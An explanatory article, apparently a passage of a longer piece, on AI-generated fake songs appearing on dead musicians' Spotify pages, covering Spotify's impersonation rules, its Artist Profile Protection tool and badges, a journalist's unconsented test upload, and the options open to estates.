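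On 20 October 2026 Spotify said it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations and removed more than 75 million from the service. Headlines differed on these figures. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, distinguished the two in the text, but the headline did not make the difference clear. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, pointed out that the 50 million may still be available through search.

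According to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), Spotify did not say what period the 75 million covered. The number is the same as a year earlier, so it may well be the old figure repeated, and adding the two to get 150 million would be a mistake.

Sony Music's total is the most relevant because it covers impersonation. By March 2026, the company had requested the removal of 135,000 fake songs that imitated its artists. But the total includes only Sony's own artists, most of whom are far better known than Foley, and some of the songs may have imitated an artist's voice without ever appearing on that artist's page.

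None of these totals measures false releases on dead musicians' pages. A streaming service could get that number from its own records by counting the releases it removed from dead artists' pages after a label or estate complained, but no service appears to have published it.

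## What now keeps false songs off a dead musician's page

Two months after "Together" appeared on Blaze Foley's page, Spotify announced stricter rules on impersonation and spam. It has since added several badges and a tool for reviewing releases. Of these measures, only the tool would have given Craig McDonald a good chance of stopping "Together" before it went live. If he had missed the tool's notice, only its strictest setting would have kept the song off the page, and Spotify may not offer that setting to everyone.

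### The rules of September 2025

The new impersonation policy mainly covers AI copies of singers' voices. Spotify allows a song to imitate a real singer only if that singer has authorised it. That rule would not have affected "Together", whose singer sounded nothing like Foley. The same announcement also described the fraud that reached Foley's page, in which uploaders deliver music, "AI-generated or otherwise", to another artist's profile. Spotify said it was working with distributors to test ways to prevent this, and promised to review complaints about misplaced music faster and let artists report it before release.

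Reporting a song before release helps only if the artist's team knows the song is coming, and McDonald didn't know about "Together" until it was on the page. Faster reviews might have shortened the week it stayed there. Spotify already had a rule against such songs in July 2025, when it removed "Together" as deceptive content, so another rule would have helped McDonald less than a warning before the release.

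Spotify announced a spam filter at the same time. It identifies uploaders who use tactics such as mass uploads, and stops recommending their music. A single song on Foley's page would probably not have triggered it. The filter is more likely to catch the scammers Time described in March 2026, who seemed to be putting the same AI songs on many artists' pages. Even then, fans could still find the songs on those pages, because the filter only affects recommendations.

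False songs kept appearing after the announcement. The one on Here We Go Magic's page, which Michigan Public covered, came in October 2025, and the false Don Williams album followed on 1 November. Spotify had barely begun to introduce the filter by then, so it would be harsh to judge the filter by these two cases. The false Sonny Criss singles are harder to excuse because they came later, in August 2026.

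### How Artist Profile Protection works

Spotify announced Artist Profile Protection on 24 March 2026, according to Schwarzkopp's (2026) article in a German trade magazine, *Spotify ermöglicht Künstler:innen mehr Kontrolle über ihr Profil*. It began as an optional tool in a limited beta (Music Business Worldwide, *Amid rise of AI deepfakes, Spotify to let artists vet releases*). It was the closest Spotify had come to meeting McDonald's demand that a page's manager approve every track.

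An Admin or Editor on the artist's team in Spotify for Artists has to switch the tool on, so it can't protect a page that nobody has claimed. Once it is on, Spotify sends a notice whenever a distributor delivers a release with the artist's name on it. The notice comes by email, according to *Zo bescherm je je Spotify-profiel tegen AI-fakes*, a Dutch guide to the tool (Hans, 2026).

The manager can then remove the artist's name from the release before it comes out or up to 28 days afterwards. The release disappears from the artist's page and no longer affects the artist's statistics or listeners' recommendations. The tool also covers releases that name the artist as a guest or remixer, so an uploader can't avoid it by listing Foley as a featured singer.

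Managers can also see the content provider, the company that delivered the release. With the tool, McDonald might have known on the first day that SoundOn had delivered "Together". Spotify warns that the provider's name may differ from the company name an artist's team knows, so an unfamiliar name is a reason to ask the distributor but doesn't prove fraud.

The tool has several gaps:

- Spotify exempts releases from some providers, which it does not name. If SoundOn was one of them, the tool would not have helped Foley.
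- Removing a musician's name doesn't necessarily remove the song from Spotify. It can stay up under any other artists listed on it.
- A release that is already on the page can be delivered again without a new check, according to Hans.
- The manager can't use the tool to remove a song that has been live for more than 28 days.

### The change of default

For a dead musician, these details matter less than what happens when nobody responds to a notice. Three versions of Spotify's help page show that the company reversed its policy on unanswered notices during the beta.

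| Help page as it stood on | If nobody acts | Who can require approval first |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2026 | The release does not list the artist | Everyone in the beta |
| 12 September 2026 | The release goes live under the artist's name | A limited test group |
| 25 November 2026 | The release goes live under the artist's name | A limited test group |

In the June version, Spotify recommended the tool to artists who had common names, had repeatedly received incorrect releases or were not actively releasing music. The last group includes nearly every dead musician. By September, Spotify had made prior approval an "advanced setting" for profiles that often receive incorrect or impersonating releases. An estate that has had one false song in ten years fits the June description much better than the September one.

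The new default makes sense for most living artists. A band that forgets to approve its own single might miss the release date after booking a tour and advertising around it. According to Houghton, Spotify tested the tool with thousands of artists, partly to avoid delaying their releases. A dead musician's estate has few release dates to meet, and if it forgets to approve an archive recording, the delay matters much less than a stranger's song appearing under the musician's name. Spotify could reasonably have kept the old default for pages with no new music in, say, five years.

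Every artist has had access to the tool since 17 November 2026, and the default setting is called "Review releases". It is less clear who can use the stricter setting, "Block releases". Houghton wrote that artists who want to approve releases manually can do so, which suggests that any artist can use it. Spotify's help page of 25 November limits it to a test group, but the page still described the whole tool as a limited beta eight days after Spotify had opened it to everyone. Hans also mentioned a test group on 18 November, but cited Spotify's help page, so this isn't independent confirmation.

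The safest assumption is therefore that any claimed page can use Review but only some can use Block. A manager can check whether a page has Block by turning the tool on and looking under Advanced settings.

Pages that use Block also get an artist key, a code that the manager can share with trusted distributors. Suppose Lost Art has Block and wants to release an unheard Foley tape. It gives the key to Secretly Distribution, which includes it in the delivery, and the release goes live without manual approval. DistroKid lets its customers enter keys during upload. Some providers don't support keys, and anyone who obtains one can use it to skip approval. An estate with nothing to release has no reason to share its key.

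### One false song on three pages

Suppose a stranger delivers the same AI-generated song to the pages of three dead musicians on 27 November 2026, for release on 4 December. Suppose also that the distributor accepts the stranger's claim to each name, and that Spotify has not exempted that distributor.

Nobody manages the first musician's page, so nobody gets a notice. The song appears on 4 December and stays until a fan or relative complains and Spotify acts. An heir who heard about it on 10 December could still claim the page, which might take a few days, and then try to remove the song with the tool before the 28 days ran out on 1 January 2027.

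The second musician's manager switched on Review in November but doesn't read the emails. The song appears on 4 December here too, and listeners can't tell the two pages apart. If the manager had opened the email on 28 November, one click would have kept the song off the page. If the manager first looks on 20 December, they can still remove the song, but it will have been up for 16 days. From 2 January, the manager would have to send Spotify a complaint, like the first musician's heir.

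The third musician's page uses Block, and its manager also ignores the emails. Because no one approves the song, it doesn't appear on the page. Spotify says that when a main artist uses Block, a release can't go live for any of the listed artists until the main artist approves it. So if the stranger named only the dead musician, the song should not come out on Spotify at all.

Review might well have kept "Together" off Foley's page, because McDonald looked after the page, knew the catalogue and would probably have acted on an email. For heirs who check the account twice a year, Review offers little more protection than leaving the page unclaimed.

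None of these settings affects other services. The stranger's distributor could deliver the song to Apple Music, Deezer and YouTube Music on the same day, and the song could appear there under all three names.

### Badges for artists

In 2026, Spotify also introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge for artist profiles that it has reviewed and found to meet its criteria for authenticity and trust. By August, hundreds of thousands of profiles had one, including those of more than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for.

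The badge describes the artist, not each song. Foley was a real person, so his page could have carried the badge on the day "Together" appeared. The badge might have made things worse by giving listeners who didn't know Foley's voice another reason to trust the song.

The "AI Persona" badge, which began to appear in mid-September 2026, marks profiles whose public identity seems to be AI-generated. Spotify judges this by the profile's name and pictures, not by how the music was made. The badge would suit an invented band like The Velvet Sundown, but not Foley's page, whatever a stranger had uploaded there, because Foley was a real person.

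By default, Spotify also leaves AI personas out of its recommendations. This could encourage uploaders to use real musicians' names, because an uploader who invents a singer now risks losing most of the listeners that recommendations bring, while a song under a real musician's name may still reach that musician's fans. Nobody seems to have measured whether uploaders have changed their behaviour.

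Since April 2026, artists have also been able to disclose in a song's credits how they used AI. These disclosures depend on the uploader's honesty, and someone who falsely claims to be Blaze Foley is unlikely to admit to using a music generator.

### 404 Media's test in September 2026

On 10 September 2026, a single called "Riding High" came out on the verified Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn. Maiberg had generated the song with Udio and released it under the band's name to see whether the fraud he had reported on in 2025 still worked. The song also reached the band's pages on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. It sounded nothing like the band's earlier work, the voice wasn't singer Gage Allison's, and the cover didn't match the band's usual style.

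Maiberg's song shows that a crude imitation could still reach four large services a year after Spotify's new rules, though a single song by one uploader can't show how often such attempts succeed. The earlier Hearing Things trial had stopped short of an upload.

According to Begeek, the band's singer found it deeply discouraging to see embarrassing songs appear under the band's name, because making and releasing music by hand was one of the last real reasons to keep going. Spotify said it was investing heavily in detection and working with distributors to stop bad deliveries at the source. Amazon Music said it was improving its detection and its work with partners and rights holders. Spotify had made much the same promises a year earlier.

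A serious objection to the test is that the band, Lathe of Heaven, had not agreed to it. Maiberg openly said he had released the song without the band's knowledge. For a time, the band's listeners were offered a fake, and the band suffered the kind of harm the article was about. The journalist at Hearing Things, by contrast, chose not to press the final button.

Maiberg could probably have learned as much with the band's permission, although finding a willing band would have taken longer. The distributor and the services would have received the same delivery. Maiberg could argue that secrecy made the test realistic, because a band that knew about the song might have behaved differently. That would matter if the services normally asked bands about new releases, but the band could have agreed to the test and still promised to answer truthfully that it had not made the song. The objection to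 the secrecy is about how Maiberg treated the band and doesn't weaken the result.

Maiberg ran the test two months before Spotify opened Artist Profile Protection to everyone, so it doesn't show how well the tool works. If he repeated it today, a band that used Review and read its email could remove the song from its Spotify page before release, unless the distributor was exempt. A band that had never turned the tool on would be no better protected than Lathe of Heaven was.

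Tidal's rules have changed too. *Tidal bans fully generated AI music* (Smith, 2026) reported the ban on 24 November. The ban should cover songs like "Riding High" and "Together" if Tidal can recognise them, but it would not apply to a false release recorded with real instruments.

### What an estate can do

An estate should first claim the musician's Spotify page, if nobody has, and give the Admin or Editor role to someone who will be around for years. If a former manager or a defunct label still controls the account, the notices may be going to an address nobody reads. The estate should then switch on Artist Profile Protection and choose Block if it is available. If it isn't, it seems worth asking Spotify for access and pointing out that the musician is dead, so any unexpected new release is suspect.

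Review requires somebody to read every notice. Checking the page every two or three weeks is a sensible backup, because it would catch a missed song while the manager can still remove it. The tool is for releases that aren't the musician's. For a typing error or the wrong cover on a genuine release, the estate should use Spotify's ordinary correction process, since only Spotify's support staff can undo a removal.

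Some false songs will already be too old for the tool. Hans gives the example of Moke, a Dutch band that stopped some time ago. New releases by AI acts have since appeared on its page. For such songs, Spotify has one form for music mixed up with another artist and another for illegal content. Hans recommends the first when two artists share a name and the second for AI fraud.

The estate should also complain to the distributor that delivered the song, whose name it may be able to find in Spotify for Artists. The distributor can withdraw the song from every service it supplied and stop paying the uploader, whereas Spotify's tool only takes the musician's name off the release on Spotify. The estate should first save the song's title, cover, copyright line and release date, because they may disappear with the song and could help connect it with others.

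Spotify says it is the only streaming service that gives artists this much control over what appears under their names. On Apple Music, Amazon Music, Tidal, Deezer and YouTube, an estate will probably have to search for the musician's name from time to time and report any false songs itself.

Some estates also have a legal claim, but pursuing it is a slow and expensive way to remove a song. Foley died in Texas, where state law protects a dead person's name, voice and likeness against unauthorised commercial use for 50 years. Clark died in Tennessee, where the protection lasts ten years and then continues for as long as the heirs keep using the name commercially. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 strengthened the protection of voices against AI copies. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a federal right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance,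 but an estate would need to check whether it has become law before relying on it. Protections against replicas are a poor fit for "Together", because the singer didn't sound like Foley and the man on the cover didn't look like him. The uploader took only Foley's name, so the older state protections for names are a better basis for a claim. The estate would still have to identify the uploader, and might spend thousands of dollars pursuing someone who had earned less than five dollars from the song.
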